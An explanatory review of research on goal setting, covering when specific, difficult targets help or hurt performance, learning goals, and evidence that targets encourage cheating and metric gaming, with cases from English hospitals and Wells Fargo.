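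Feedback without a goal gives people information but no standard to judge it by. In Bandura and Simon's study, dieters who kept daily records of their eating but set no goals ate no differently from a control group. Those who used the records to set goals ate significantly less than those who only kept records.

People need feedback to tell whether they are meeting a goal. At Emery Air Freight, an American cargo company, employees had a group performance target, and performance rose markedly while managers posted the group's progress and each employee kept a personal record. When the posting and the records stopped, performance fell back to or near its earlier level, even though the target remained. In another field study, bakery workers who had a specific, hard safety goal and could see a graph of their results worked much more safely until the researchers took the graph away. Because performance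 rose and then fell again in both workplaces, a general improvement over time can't explain the results.

Erez (1977) provided the first statistical test of the idea that goals need feedback to work. Participants compared lists of numbers, set themselves goals and then did a second round. Half of them had learned their scores from the first round. The correlation between goal and performance was 0.60 for this half and 0.01 for the others, so the others' goals were almost useless for predicting how well they would do. One reason may be that people who don't know their own scores can't choose sensible goals.

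A goal without feedback can make performance worse. In an arithmetic experiment by Strang, Lawrence and Fowler (1978), people with hard goals and no feedback finished no faster than the control group and made more errors.

Mento and colleagues pooled the three studies (170 participants in total) that compared specific, hard goals with and without feedback. Adding feedback had an effect of *d* = 0.87. Chance accounts for about 83% of the variation between the studies, so they are reasonably consistent, though three small studies are unlikely to reveal much inconsistency. By the usual conversion, feedback raised output by about 17%, roughly twice the gain from replacing "do your best" with a specific, hard goal.

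The larger set of studies shows a weaker effect. Specific, hard goals had an advantage of 0.50 over vague goals in experiments with explicit feedback and 0.41 in experiments without it, and the researchers could not confirm that feedback made a difference. The three studies make a fairer comparison because only the feedback differed. But people can often see their own progress without being told. A typist can count the letters left in the stack, so a formal report adds little. A family trying to save electricity, as in one of the three studies, usually can't see how much it is using. The 0.87 therefore applies best to work where progress is hard to see.

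Locke and colleagues conclude that goals and feedback are both necessary. This goes somewhat beyond their evidence, since none of the studies they reviewed compared all four combinations in the table. A safer conclusion is that people who can't tell how they are doing get much less from a target, and sometimes nothing.

### Ability and resources

People working at the limit of their ability can't respond to a higher target. Organ (1977) gave people either moderate or hard goals for solving anagrams and found no difference in performance. No group reached even the moderate goal on average, so the hard one was probably unrealistic. Lack of ability also weakens commitment, because people tend to abandon a goal once they see they have no chance of reaching it. When people don't know how to do a complex task, a target may even distract them from learning how.

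Time and information matter too. Bavelas and Lee (1978) gave people fifteen minutes for an addition task and never told them how fast they needed to work to reach their goal. Harder goals didn't improve performance, though they did in five of the same researchers' other experiments.

In workplaces, people also need equipment and support from the organization. Latham and Yukl (1975) found no benefit from goal setting in one of their two groups of loggers, and one possible reason was weak support. Ivancevich (1974) gave a similar explanation for why goals worked better in one factory than in another. Both explanations came after the results, and neither study deliberately varied support. Still, it is hard to see how goals could work without equipment and support. The truck crews' target, for example, would have achieved nothing if their trucks had already been full.

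### Conflicting goals

People who pursue one goal may have less time or less reason to pursue another. In 1980, Locke and colleagues noted that researchers had paid little attention to this conflict. Seijts and Latham studied it in 2000 with a social dilemma, in which each participant could earn more by acting selfishly but everyone earned more if all cooperated. Groups performed better when members' personal goals were compatible with the group's goal, but specific and difficult personal goals that conflicted with it made the group perform worse.

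The other conditions don't protect against this problem. Strong commitment and good feedback make a person pursue a personal target more effectively, so the group loses more. The same thing can happen within one person's job. Suppose a call-center worker has to answer sixty calls a day and also make sure every caller's problem is solved. If only the number of calls has a target and a daily report, the drivers' experiment suggests that she will improve mostly on the number of calls.

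## When does "do your best" do as well or better?

"Do your best" can match or beat a specific, difficult performance goal when people don't yet know how to do a task, can't easily tell which methods work, or learn their results too late to adjust. Even then, a specific goal to discover methods, or a series of short-term targets, has usually done better than "do your best". Results from exercise and creative work are harder to explain, because vague goals have sometimes done as well as exact ones there even when the task was simple.

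### Complex tasks

A task is more complex when it involves more separate actions and pieces of information, when these depend more closely on each other, and when they change more during the work. Wood, Mento and Locke (1987) sorted goal-setting experiments by complexity, from reaction-time tests and brainstorming at the simple end to business simulations and scientific work at the complex end. The advantage of specific, difficult goals over "do your best" fell from an effect size of about 0.8 on the simplest tasks to about 0.4 on the most complex.

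Goals still helped on complex work, but only about half as much. Part of the drop may come from outside influences such as funding and luck, which lower *d* for scientists as terrain and weather do for loggers. But an average of 0.4 could include some tasks on which goals did harm. The best-known evidence of harm comes from people learning to direct air traffic.

### Learning to land planes

*Ability/Motivation Interactions in Complex Skill* (Kanfer and Ackerman, 1988) describes three experiments with 1,010 US Air Force trainees, which the researchers published in a journal the following year. They assumed that people have limited attention, and that someone with a performance goal uses some of it to keep checking the score, comparing it with the goal and reacting to the gap. A beginner needs all available attention to understand the task, so a goal should hurt at that stage. After some practice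 the task takes less attention, and the goal should begin to help.

An earlier experiment by Frederick Kanfer and Stevenson had shown directly that assessing your own progress can hurt performance. People memorized material and were interrupted at regular intervals. During the interruptions, some answered questions about how well they were doing, some did a simple sum, and the rest only waited. Those who assessed their own progress did about as badly on the memory task as those who did sums, and both groups did worse than those who waited.

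The air-traffic task was demanding. A new landing request came in every seven seconds, and the trainee used four keys to move the plane into one of twelve holding positions, bring it down to the lowest level and send it to one of four runways. Six rules governed these moves. For example, a DC-10 could use a short runway only if the runway was not icy and the wind was below 40 knots. The weather changed about twice a minute. In each ten-minute trial, trainees earned 50 points for each landing and lost 10 for each broken rule and 100 for each plane that ran out of fuel.

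The researchers chose goals that only about one person in ten had reached at the relevant stage of practice in earlier trials. The table shows what they varied and how people with a goal performed compared with people told to do their best.

| Experiment | Trainees analyzed | Preparation | Goal | Result compared with "do your best" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 316 | One practice trial | 1,900 points on trials 2–4 of 10 | No overall difference |
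| 2 | 142, compared with the group without a goal in experiment 1 | Four practice trials | 2,200 points on trials 5–7 of 10 | Faster improvement |
| 3, keystroke training | 274 | Practice at typing key sequences | 2,200 points on trials 1–3 of 6 | Worse |
| 3, rule training | 278 | Practice at applying the six rules | 2,200 points on trials 1–3 of 6 | Better |

Seijts and Latham (2005), in *Learning versus performance goals*, write that a specific, challenging performance goal harms people in the early stages of learning. Kanfer and Ackerman's experiments support a narrower claim, since the early goal in experiment 1 did no overall harm. They suspect that trainees thought the goal was out of reach and largely ignored it. The trainees expected to score about 1,600 points, below the goal of 1,900, and checked their progress on fewer than five of 27 opportunities. But they also reported thinking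 about the goal almost all the time, so this explanation is uncertain.

Experiment 3 is the most informative because the researchers controlled what people knew before they received the goal. Both kinds of training took about forty minutes, but only the rule training taught people how the task worked. Both seem to have helped. On their first full trial, trained people without a goal landed about 12 planes, compared with about 8.5 for the untrained group in experiment 1.

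Among the trainees who had practiced only keystrokes, those with a goal landed fewer planes, and the drop was largest for those with lower scores on the military's aptitude tests. The gap remained on the sixth trial, three trials after the goal had ended. These trainees also reported more stray thoughts and more frustration with themselves. Among the trainees who had learned the rules, the goal helped, and it helped those with lower aptitude scores most. They landed as many planes as the trainees with higher scores.

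Even so, across the whole experiment, trainees with a goal made more errors, averaging 12.3 per trial compared with 10.8 for the others. They also remembered slightly less about the rules afterward, scoring 5.0 out of 14 on a written test compared with 5.5.

The goal in experiment 3 was also far too high for beginners. The researchers had picked 2,200 points as a hard target for people on their fifth to seventh trials. Reaching it takes at least 44 landings, and the average on the first full trial was about 12. The harm may therefore have come partly from a hopeless target and not only from a shortage of attention. But the same target helped the people who had learned the rules, even though they started out landing about as many planes as the others, so the height of the goal can't have been the only cause.

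The design had weaknesses too. In experiment 1, whole training groups of 25 to 29 recruits received the same instruction, so another difference between groups, such as tiredness, could look like an effect of the goal. Experiment 2 had no control group of its own. Experiment 3 is stronger because the researchers randomly assigned the goal within each kind of training, but they described the interaction they found on the first trial as not large.

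### Searching for a method

Earley, Connolly and Ekegren (1989) asked people to predict stock prices from several pieces of information about each company. There are many ways to combine such information and no obvious best one. People given a specific, difficult goal switched strategies more and predicted less accurately than people told to do their best.

According to the theory, goals improve performance partly by making people search for strategies. Whether that search helps probably depends on what people can learn from each attempt. A truck driver who changed how he loaded his truck found out whether the change worked as soon as the truck reached the scale. Someone predicting stock prices can use a good method and still be wrong several times in a row, because prices also depend on things nobody can foresee. Under pressure to hit a number, people are likely to drop a good method after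 a few misses. People told to do their best have less reason to panic and can test one method for longer.

Seijts and Latham accept this explanation. They write that a performance goal makes some people so anxious to do well that they look for strategies unsystematically and take longer to find good ones. By 2013, Locke and Latham accepted that "do your best" can be the better instruction when people are new to a complex task, have no strategy to guide them and face immediate pressure to perform well.

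### Learning goals

Supporters of goal setting replied that these experiments had used the wrong kind of specific goal, and that people who lack knowledge should have the goal of acquiring it. Winters and Latham (1996) tested this in *The Effect of Learning versus Outcome Goals* ("outcome goal" is another name for a performance goal). They had 114 business students produce schedules, a task with a simple and a complex version.

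On the simple version, students with a performance goal produced more correct schedules than students told to do their best. On the complex version, students with a specific, difficult learning goal did better than both other groups. They also used more effective strategies than the others, as we would expect if the goal worked by improving their methods, and they were more confident than the students told to do their best.

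*The Effect of Learning versus Outcome Goals* leaves open whether a performance goal does harm on such a task or just fails to help. *The effect of distal learning, outcome, and proximal goals* (2001) later found harm. Its 96 participants had to acquire knowledge before they could build class schedules correctly, and those told to do their best outperformed those with a specific, difficult performance goal. A specific, difficult learning goal did improve results.

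Seijts and Latham used a more realistic task, a computer game based on the history of the American cellular telephone industry. Players ran a company for thirteen simulated years, making decisions each year in ten areas, such as pricing, advertising and borrowing. After the eighth year, the government deregulated the industry. Players received warnings beforehand, but strategies that had worked became less effective, and they had to find new ones.

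The researchers gave some players a performance goal of reaching a 21% market share, gave others a learning goal of finding and carrying out at least six strategies for increasing market share, and told the rest to do their best. Players with the learning goal achieved almost twice the market share of those with the performance goal. Players with the performance goal did not do significantly better or worse than those told to do their best.

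The comparison doesn't show whether players benefited from the exact number of strategies or from being told to look for strategies at all. The learning goal was also advice about how to approach the game, which players told to do their best didn't get. A fairer test of specificity would include a group told to find as many good strategies as they could.

It also matters that Latham co-wrote most of the studies in this reply and that their samples were small. If Winters and Latham divided their students evenly among three kinds of goal and two versions of the task, each group had 19 people. Experiments that small probably overstate the effect, as the small early studies probably did.

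Learning goals have also done worse than "do your best". Brown and Seijts (2006) randomly assigned 38 student teams to training based on learning goals, performance goals or "do your best", and the teams with learning goals performed worst. The teams also had behavioral observation scales, which list what effective team members do. The researchers suggest that these lists made learning goals unnecessary, since the teams already knew what good teamwork looked like. This fits the argument that a learning goal wastes time when people already know the method. But the researchers offered this explanation after seeing the result, and the study had only about thirteen teams per condition.

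### Near-term goals

"Do your best" can also beat a specific goal when the goal is distant. Latham and Seijts (1999) ran a business game in which they paid students for each toy made and changed the prices without warning. Students with only a distant goal for the whole game earned significantly less than students told to do their best. Students who also had near-term goals for shorter stretches of the game earned more than either other group and felt more capable.

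Near-term goals were probably useful because prices kept changing. Suppose a student has a goal for the whole session and plans around the opening prices. If the price of her main product falls halfway through, she may keep making it and find out only at the end that she has missed her goal. With a goal for every few minutes, she would find out much sooner that her plan had stopped working. Near-term goals therefore work partly as feedback, and they also keep the next reference point close.

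Near-term goals are less useful when early results are a poor guide to later ones. The toy makers could judge their progress from their first few minutes of earnings, because the same activity produced the final total. A company developing a new drug can set monthly targets for the number of compounds it tests, but meeting them may not bring it closer to an effective drug.

### Do the replies rescue the theory?

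Specific, difficult goals can still improve complex work, but Locke's 1968 proposition that they beat "do your best" is no longer defensible as a general statement about performance goals. The revised claim is that a specific, difficult goal helps when it directs people to whatever limits their performance, which may be effort or knowledge.

The revised theory would be untestable if researchers could call a task "complex" whenever a performance goal failed. Some experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decided in advance who would lack knowledge. Kanfer and Ackerman gave people different training and correctly predicted that the same goal would help one group and hurt the other. Winters and Latham varied the complexity of the same type of work, and the most effective kind of goal changed with it, as the revised theory predicted.

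The revision is harder to apply outside the laboratory. A manager whose team is missing its targets has to judge whether the team isn't trying hard enough or doesn't know how to do better, and the two can look much the same from a distance. The advice to set a learning goal first and a performance goal later also assumes someone can tell when the learning is finished. In the cellular telephone game, players who had mastered the market before deregulation had to start learning again after it.

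### Vague goals in exercise

People often set exact targets for exercise, such as walking 10,000 steps a day. Many health professionals follow the "SMART" rule that goals should be specific, measurable, achievable, realistic and time-bound. In *Goal Setting in Exercise and Physical Activity*, an expert statement for the professional body Exercise and Sports Science Australia, Swann, Buchan and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on this rule. They cite a meta-analysis by McEwan and colleagues, in which goal setting had a medium-sized effect on physical activity (*d* = 0.55, 95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.67), but specific goals did no better than vague ones such as "be more active".

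This is weaker evidence against exact goals than it looks. McEwan and colleagues reviewed programs with several components, so people with a vague goal may also have had a step counter, a plan or regular contact with a coach. Any of these could give a vague goal some of the benefits of an exact one. Someone who sees 6,000 steps on a counter every evening can decide to aim for 7,000, even if the program gave them only a vague goal. The programs also differed in their participants and methods, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the goal's wording.

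McEwan and colleagues also found that daily goals, alone or combined with weekly ones, increased physical activity, but weekly goals alone did not. Like the toy-making experiment, this suggests that people do better when the next target is close.

Experiments on walking give a more direct comparison, and their results depend on how active people already are. Hawkins and colleagues (2020) asked physically active and inactive adults to walk for six minutes with different kinds of goal. One was an open goal, such as "see how far you can walk", which invites people to explore what they can do without setting a target. Active people walked farthest with a specific goal, and inactive people walked farthest with an open one.

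Swann and colleagues interpret such results through goal-setting theory. They argue that exercise is complex for beginners, who have to choose a type, fit it into the day and keep themselves motivated. This complexity is a good reason to give beginners a learning goal for their first months, such as trying four ways to fit more walking into a week. But it doesn't explain the six-minute test well, since even inactive adults know how to walk.

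A more likely explanation is that inactive people expect to fail. Swann and colleagues point out that people either reach a specific goal or miss it, while with an open goal any distance counts as progress. An unfit person with a specific goal may slow down if she realizes after two minutes that she will miss it, which can't happen with an open goal. If this is right, the open goal helped mainly by protecting people's motivation, rather than by helping them learn.

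The SMART rule also differs from the theory it supposedly applies, since it asks for realistic goals and Locke and Latham recommend difficult ones. When a SMART goal does no better than a vague one, the target may have been too easy, as in the proofreading experiment where everyone beat the goal anyway. And we can't tell from a six-minute walk whether people will still be exercising a year later, which is what matters most to a health professional.

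### Vague goals in creative work

A common worry is that an exact target makes people less creative because they stop exploring once they have enough acceptable ideas. *SMART goals are no more effective for creative performance than do-your-best goals* (Pietsch, Riddell and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 247 people that tested this. A student thesis, *An Experimental Test of the Effects of Goal Types on Creative Performance* (Pietsch, 2020), gives more details of what appears to be the same experiment.

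Participants had two minutes to think of alternative uses for a newspaper. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three goals and gave them two minutes to do the same for a paperclip:

- People with a do-your-best goal heard that they should do their best to generate ideas.
- People with an open goal heard that they should see how many uses they could come up with.
- People with a SMART goal chose their own target between 1 and 20 uses, which was supposed to be challenging but realistic in light of their first attempt.

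The results, adjusted for how well people did with the newspaper, were almost the same for all three goals. An idea counted as original if no more than 10% of participants gave it.

| Goal | Usable ideas | Original ideas |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | 4.00 | 2.51 |
| Do your best | 3.96 | 2.66 |
| Open | 3.55 | 2.40 |

None of the differences between the three goals was statistically significant in this analysis, so the exact goals neither helped nor harmed creativity. This does not fit goal-setting theory well, because brainstorming is among the simple tasks on which Wood, Mento and Locke found the greatest benefit. The theory's exception for complex new tasks does not apply, because participants already knew how to think of uses for a paperclip.

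Still, the experiment was too small to show that the goals were equally good. Pietsch planned the sample to detect effects above 0.40, but the average effect of goals in the review by Epton and colleagues was 0.34. A rough calculation from the confidence intervals in the thesis suggests that a specific goal could have produced anywhere from about 0.6 fewer ideas than "do your best" to 0.6 more, or about 15% either way on an average of four ideas. That range includes the 7% gain in output that a typical field effect implies.

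The researchers tested only the two vague goals for equivalence, and they could not confirm it. Before they adjusted for the first attempt, people told to do their best had produced significantly more ideas than people with an open goal (4.16 against 3.32). Unlike "see how many," the wording of the open goal, "do your best" implies that people should try hard. Researchers should therefore be careful about treating all vague goals as one category.

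Like the students in the exam experiment, participants with a SMART goal chose their own targets and could pick easy ones, which probably made the SMART goal less effective.

### Tasks that weaken the case for a performance goal

The evidence for performance goals is weakest when the task is new to the person, nobody knows which method will work, or results arrive slowly.

Novelty depends on the person as much as the task. Landing a plane is complicated, but an experienced pilot can aim for a precise touchdown point, while a student is still trying to remember what each control does. With enough practice the student will probably be ready for the same target, so the objection to a performance goal applies only while the student is learning.

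Practice may not be enough when the method is unknown. A chemist with thirty years of experience may not know how to make a particular compound, and a deadline doesn't help her choose which reaction to try. A goal to test five approaches at least directs her effort toward finding out. Slow feedback makes this worse, because people can spend months on a bad method before discovering it is bad. A forester who changes how he plants seedlings may wait a decade to see the effect on timber yields. A yield target gives him almost nothing to act on in the meantime, unless an early measure, such as how many seedlings survive the first winter, reliably predicts the harvest.

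## What goes wrong when people are given a target?

People with a specific, difficult target are more likely than others to exaggerate their results, take gambles and neglect whatever the target leaves out. But most participants in the experiments reported honestly, and some organizations made large, real gains even though some of their staff cheated. These problems are usually worst when people report their own results or when nobody measures an important part of the work.

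### Students who marked their own work

In most goal-setting experiments the researcher counts the output, so participants can't cheat. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, let the participants do the counting. They gave 154 students seven letters at a time and one minute to make as many English words from them as possible. After two practice rounds, the students played seven rounds under one of three instructions:

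- One group heard "do your best" and received $10 for taking part.
- Another had a goal of nine words per round and also received $10, whatever the results.
- The last group had the same goal and an envelope of 14 one-dollar bills. They could keep $2 for each round in which they reached nine words and had to return the rest.

Nine words was a difficult goal. The researchers had tried the game on 70 other people and chosen a level that only the top tenth reached.

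Afterward, the students checked their words with a Scrabble dictionary and ticked a box for each round to show whether they had made at least nine valid ones. The do-your-best group answered the same question, although nine had not been their goal. The experimenters left the room, and the students put their unsigned workbooks and answer sheets into separate sealed boxes, so they had good reason to think nobody could compare the two. But each workbook ended with an extra round whose letters were unique to that student and also appeared on the answer sheet. This let the researchers match the papers and count false claims without learning anyone's name.

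| | Do your best | Goal of nine words | Goal of nine words, with pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57 | 44 | 53 |
| Average valid words per round | 5.46 | 5.83 | 6.17 |
| Rounds with nine or more words | 12.0% | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| Rounds in which students claimed nine or more | 13.5% | 17.7% | 33.3% |
| Students who overstated at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| False claims in rounds with exactly eight words | 4 of 27 | 10 of 29 | 16 of 33 |

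Students who just missed the nine-word goal were the most likely to lie. When students had made eight valid words, 15% of the do-your-best reports were false, compared with 34% for the unpaid goal and 48% for the paid one. Students with a goal who lied about some rounds but not others had made an average of 7.46 words in the rounds they lied about and 5.00 in the rounds they reported honestly. Schweitzer and his colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a small lie is easier to justify and a narrow failure is harder to accept. It also fits the idea that goals act as reference points, since one more word matters far more to someone with eight than to someone with four.

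Careless students should undercount about as often as they overcount, and the do-your-best group did. Students in both goal groups overcounted significantly more often than they undercounted, so carelessness can't explain the pattern. They weren't simply after money, either. Students in the paid group could have kept all $14 without any risk, but only one took a dollar for a round that he or she admitted missing. Others took unearned money only after overstating their scores.

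The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they represent only 6, 10 and 16 students. The difference between the unpaid goal and "do your best" is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and only on a one-sided test, which counts differences only in the predicted direction. The difference between the paid goal and "do your best" is much more secure. Students lied somewhat more with the paid goal than with the unpaid one, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

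The goals didn't clearly improve output. Based on the averages in the table, the advantage over "do your best" was about *d* = 0.2 for the unpaid goal and 0.4 for the paid one, but the overall test was not significant. The researchers point out that one-minute rounds leave little room for persistence.

### The case against routine goal setting

The word game became part of a broader criticism of goal setting. In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) argued that managers should treat goals like a prescription drug, with careful doses and close supervision. They wrote a "warning label" of ten questions for managers to ask before setting a goal, such as whether it is too specific and how it might affect risk-taking. They describe several kinds of harm, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

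There is good experimental evidence that targets narrow people's attention. Staw and Boettger (1990) asked students to proofread a paragraph, supposedly for a business-school brochure, that contained both grammatical mistakes and obvious errors of content. Students told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than students told to correct the grammar or to correct the content. The students given specific goals did what the researchers asked, which shows the problem with exact goals. If a manager forgets to mention something important, employees who would otherwise have noticed it can miss it.

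Adding a second goal doesn't always solve the problem. In a stock-selection task, Gilliland and Landis (1992) gave people goals for both quantity and quality. When both goals were difficult, people sacrificed quality to meet the quantity goal.

A goal can also lead people to stop once they reach it. Ordóñez and her colleagues cite a 1997 study of New York taxi drivers by Colin Camerer and others, which suggested that drivers aim for a fixed daily income and go home early on busy rainy days. In 2015, however, the economist Henry Farber analyzed records of every trip over five years and found that drivers generally worked more when they could earn more. He also found that they didn't earn more per hour in the rain, so they can't have gone home because they reached a daily target sooner.

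The argument about risk follows from treating goals as reference points. In the formula used earlier, a result *x* above the goal is worth √*x* and a result below it is worth −2√(−*x*). Suppose a salesperson is ten sales short of her goal. She can follow a safe plan that is certain to bring five sales, or a risky one with an even chance of ten or none.

- The safe plan leaves her five short, which is worth −2√5, or about −4.5.
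- The risky plan is worth half of 0 plus half of −2√10, or about −3.2.

She prefers the gamble, although both plans bring five sales on average. A colleague with no goal, who counts every sale as a gain from zero, values the safe plan at √5 (about 2.2) and the gamble at half of √10 (about 1.6), so he chooses the safe plan. Larrick, Heath and Wu found this pattern in experiments: people with specific, challenging goals chose riskier strategies and gambles than people with easier or vague ones. A company may want its salespeople to take more risks, but this is a problem when the employee benefits from a success and somebody else bears the loss.

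The word game is the main experiment on dishonesty, and the rest of the evidence consists of company scandals. In the early 1990s, the American retailer Sears set its auto-repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour. Staff overcharged customers and sold them repairs they didn't need, and the chairman admitted that the company's goal setting had contributed. The case is fairly persuasive because the misconduct directly helped staff meet the quota.

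The Ford Pinto is a weaker case. Ordóñez and her colleagues blame its fires on Ford's goal of building a car for under $2,000 that weighed less than 2,000 pounds. They repeat the well-known story that executives calculated that lawsuits would be cheaper than a repair. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz showed in 1991 that the calculation was done for federal regulators and concerned fuel leaks in rollovers across all American cars, not lawsuits over the Pinto. The cost and weight limits may still have led to a worse design, but the story is poor evidence that they did.

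Goals can damage cooperation as well as honesty. Wright and colleagues (1993) found that people may help coworkers less when they focus on a specific goal of their own. In negotiations, challenging goals have raised individual negotiators' results but lowered the two sides' joint profit, and negotiators with goals more often fail to agree. Personal goals similarly made groups do worse in the social dilemma. Goals can also harm learning, as the air-traffic and stock-prediction experiments showed.

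People who miss a goal may feel worse afterward. In *Goal Missed, Self Hit*, Höpfner and Keith (2021) asked 185 people to solve seven of ten intelligence-test items, then gave some of them made-up feedback that they had succeeded or failed. Those told they had failed ended up with lower mood, self-esteem and motivation than those told they had succeeded. A second experiment, with 86 people, made the task harder for some of them and had similar results. This matters because the usual advice is to set goals that about nine people in ten will miss. But both experiments compared failure with success rather than a goal with "do your best", so we can't tell from them whether the average person would be happier without a goal.

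### The argument with Locke and Latham

Locke and Latham replied in the same journal in 2009. They objected mainly that their critics had relied on anecdotes and ignored hundreds of controlled studies. They accepted the word-game experiment but asked whether its result was typical. They also noted that they had been among the first to warn of the dangers of goals. In 2006 they had listed ten pitfalls and recommended remedies such as control systems, ethical leadership and firing anyone who cheats. The exchange became personal, and they described their critics as "reporters with an axe to grind".

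In their rejoinder, *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) conceded that cheating was not a typical finding, but argued that this was because researchers rarely gave participants the chance to cheat, gamble or neglect anything that mattered. They also defended anecdotes as a reason to investigate. One of their examples was General Motors, which in 2002 had 28.2% of the American market for cars and light trucks and set a goal of 29%. Its executives wore pins with the number 29 while the company offered interest-free loans and lost money on its sales. Latham and Locke (2009) responded again in the same issue with *Science and Ethics*, whose subtitle is a question about what should count as evidence against goal setting.

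The critics are right about the design of the experiments. If participants have one task and the researcher keeps score, the study can't detect dishonesty or neglect of other tasks, however often researchers repeat it. Four hundred such studies show that goals raise output, but they don't show that goals are harmless.

Locke and Latham are right about the anecdotes. Critics chose General Motors because it later came close to bankruptcy. To learn anything about market-share goals from its case, we would need to know how many companies set similar goals without harm, and how many got into similar trouble without such goals. The two sides also agree more than their tone suggests. Both accept that goals can encourage cheating and recommend supervision, but they disagree about how often cheating happens and whether simple controls are enough. *Goals Gone Wild* also claims that the harm outweighs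 the benefit "in many situations". Neither side had the evidence to test this, which would have required measuring the gains and the harm in the same workplaces.

### Later research on goals and dishonesty

Later research supports the critics' basic claim. *What Causes Unethical Behavior?* (Belle and Cantarelli, 2017) combined 137 experiments from 73 articles on many possible causes. Challenging performance goals were among the factors that increased unethical behavior, along with time pressure, greed and seeing members of one's own group misbehave. Only some of the experiments concerned goals, so there is much less evidence about goals than the total suggests.

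Setting high goals repeatedly may increase cheating. *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers*, a Quartz article, describes an experiment in which 159 students did a series of tasks for money with high, low, rising, falling or do-your-best goals. More students cheated when given high goals, and the effect grew with the number of high goals in a row. The researchers, Welsh and Ordóñez, attributed this to mental depletion, the idea that people use up a limited supply of self-control. That explanation now looks doubtful, because a 2016 replication by 23 laboratories found almost no depletion effect. The students may still have cheated more for some other reason, such as frustration.

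Another possible mechanism is moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that something they would normally consider wrong is acceptable. *Motivated to disengage* proposes that high goals encourage it by changing how people reason about anything that would help them reach the goal. If so, the people most committed to a goal might be the most likely to cheat for it. But in the word game, the students who lied were no more committed to the goal than those who didn't.

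The type of goal also matters. *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side* (Welsh, Bush and colleagues, 2019) reports that learning goals reduced unethical behavior without reducing performance, while more difficult outcome goals made the behavior worse. Someone with a learning goal, such as discovering four methods, has no score to exaggerate, but they could still make up a method.

Studies of students point the same way. *Under Pressure to Achieve?* reports two experiments in which students cheated least when the instructions emphasized learning and left them some choice. Instructions that emphasized learning in a controlling tone didn't help, so the wording may matter as much as the goal. *Elucidating the associations between achievement goals and academic dishonesty*, a meta-analysis of 33 studies with 19,787 participants, starts from an established link between a focus on learning and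 less cheating, and mixed earlier findings about a focus on showing competence. It covers students' general attitudes rather than exact targets, and most of the studies asked students to report their own cheating, which those who cheat have some reason to hide.

Not every experiment finds that the type of goal affects lying. In *Managing in the new normal*, a study of remote work, participants lied equally often under each type of goal setting, though they lied more in the second work session than in the first. Differences between types of goal may be harder to detect than the difference between having a goal and not having one.

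Many of the experiments that found harm come from a small group. Ordóñez co-wrote the word-game study, the study of repeated goals, *Goals Gone Wild* and, with Welsh, a 2015 review of the subject, *Immoral goals*. Latham's work on learning goals has the same weakness. We can be fairly confident that a hard goal increases false reporting when people check their own work anonymously. We know much less about how large the increase is, or whether it still occurs when a supervisor might check the work.

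### Waiting times in the English health service

The United Kingdom's public health services are a better test of targets than a corporate scandal, because parts of the country run separate systems and not all of them used targets in the same way. From 2001, the British government published annual star ratings for English hospitals and ambulance services. The ratings depended heavily on a few targets, and managers of the lowest-rated organizations risked losing their jobs. Two of the main targets were for nearly all patients to leave the emergency department within four hours and for ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes.

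Performance on both targets improved quickly. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004, according to the National Audit Office, the government's independent auditor. The ambulance target had existed since 1996, but by 1999 some services still reached only 40% of the calls in time. After the target became part of the star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70%.

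Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined how much of this was real in a 2006 paper titled *What's Measured Is What Matters*. They found a lot of metric gaming, which means improving the measured number without improving, or while harming, what the number stands for. Some of their examples involve false records, and others involve real work that staff moved around to suit the target:

- About a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times to bring them under eight minutes. Some services' records showed a large cluster of times just below eight minutes and very few just above.
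- Services decided for themselves which calls were life-threatening, and the proportion ranged from under 10% to over 50%.
- Some patients had to wait in ambulances outside the hospital, because the four hours began only when they entered the department.
- Some hospitals brought in extra staff and canceled operations during the period when inspectors measured waiting times.

The cluster just under eight minutes closely resembles the word game result, where students lied most often when they had eight words. But the recorded times are more ambiguous, because the cluster could also come from crews driving faster when they could still make the deadline.

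The most serious harm was to patients the target didn't cover. Bristol Eye Hospital met its waiting-time target for new patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. The hospital's incident reports suggested that 25 patients lost some or all of their vision over two years as a result.

Gaming was therefore common, but it doesn't account for the whole improvement. In 2004–05, 96% of patients left the emergency department within four hours according to official figures, but only 77% did according to an independent survey of patients. Patients may misremember their waits, but a 19-point gap is too large to dismiss. Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody could say how much of the reported gain was real, because the government had made little effort to check.

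Comparisons with Scotland suggest that much of the gain was genuine. Scotland had a similar health service but no comparable regime of targets and penalties. In papers from 2008 and 2010, Carol Propper and colleagues compared waiting times for planned hospital treatment in England and Scotland. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in Scotland from the change in England, so that trends affecting both countries equally, such as better surgical techniques, cancel out. They found that the English regime shortened long waits, with no sign that hospitals had diverted effort from less closely monitored work. National averages can miss harm to a small group, though, so the eye patients in Bristol could lose their sight without affecting the overall result.

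Gwyn Bevan and Richard Hamblin (2009) compare ambulance services in England, Wales and Scotland. All three countries had the eight-minute target, but only England counted it toward a public rating that could embarrass a service, and only England met it. The English figures include the "corrected" times, so the true gap was smaller than the reported one. Still, the comparison suggests that a specific number achieved little by itself.

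### Accounts that customers didn't ask for

Sales targets did more harm at the American bank Wells Fargo, and their benefit is harder to identify. The bank made money by selling each customer several products, such as a checking account, a savings account and a credit card. It reported an average of about six products per household and wanted eight. Branch employees had sales quotas, which managers tracked closely.

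In September 2016, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, fined the bank $100 million. According to the order, the bank's own analysis showed that employees had opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for about 565,000 credit cards that customers might not have authorized. Employees sometimes made the new accounts look genuine by moving customers' money into them without permission. The bank fired about 5,300 people for such conduct over several years. In 2017 it reviewed a longer period and raised the number of suspect accounts to about 3.5 million. In 2020 it agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal investigations into the sales practices.

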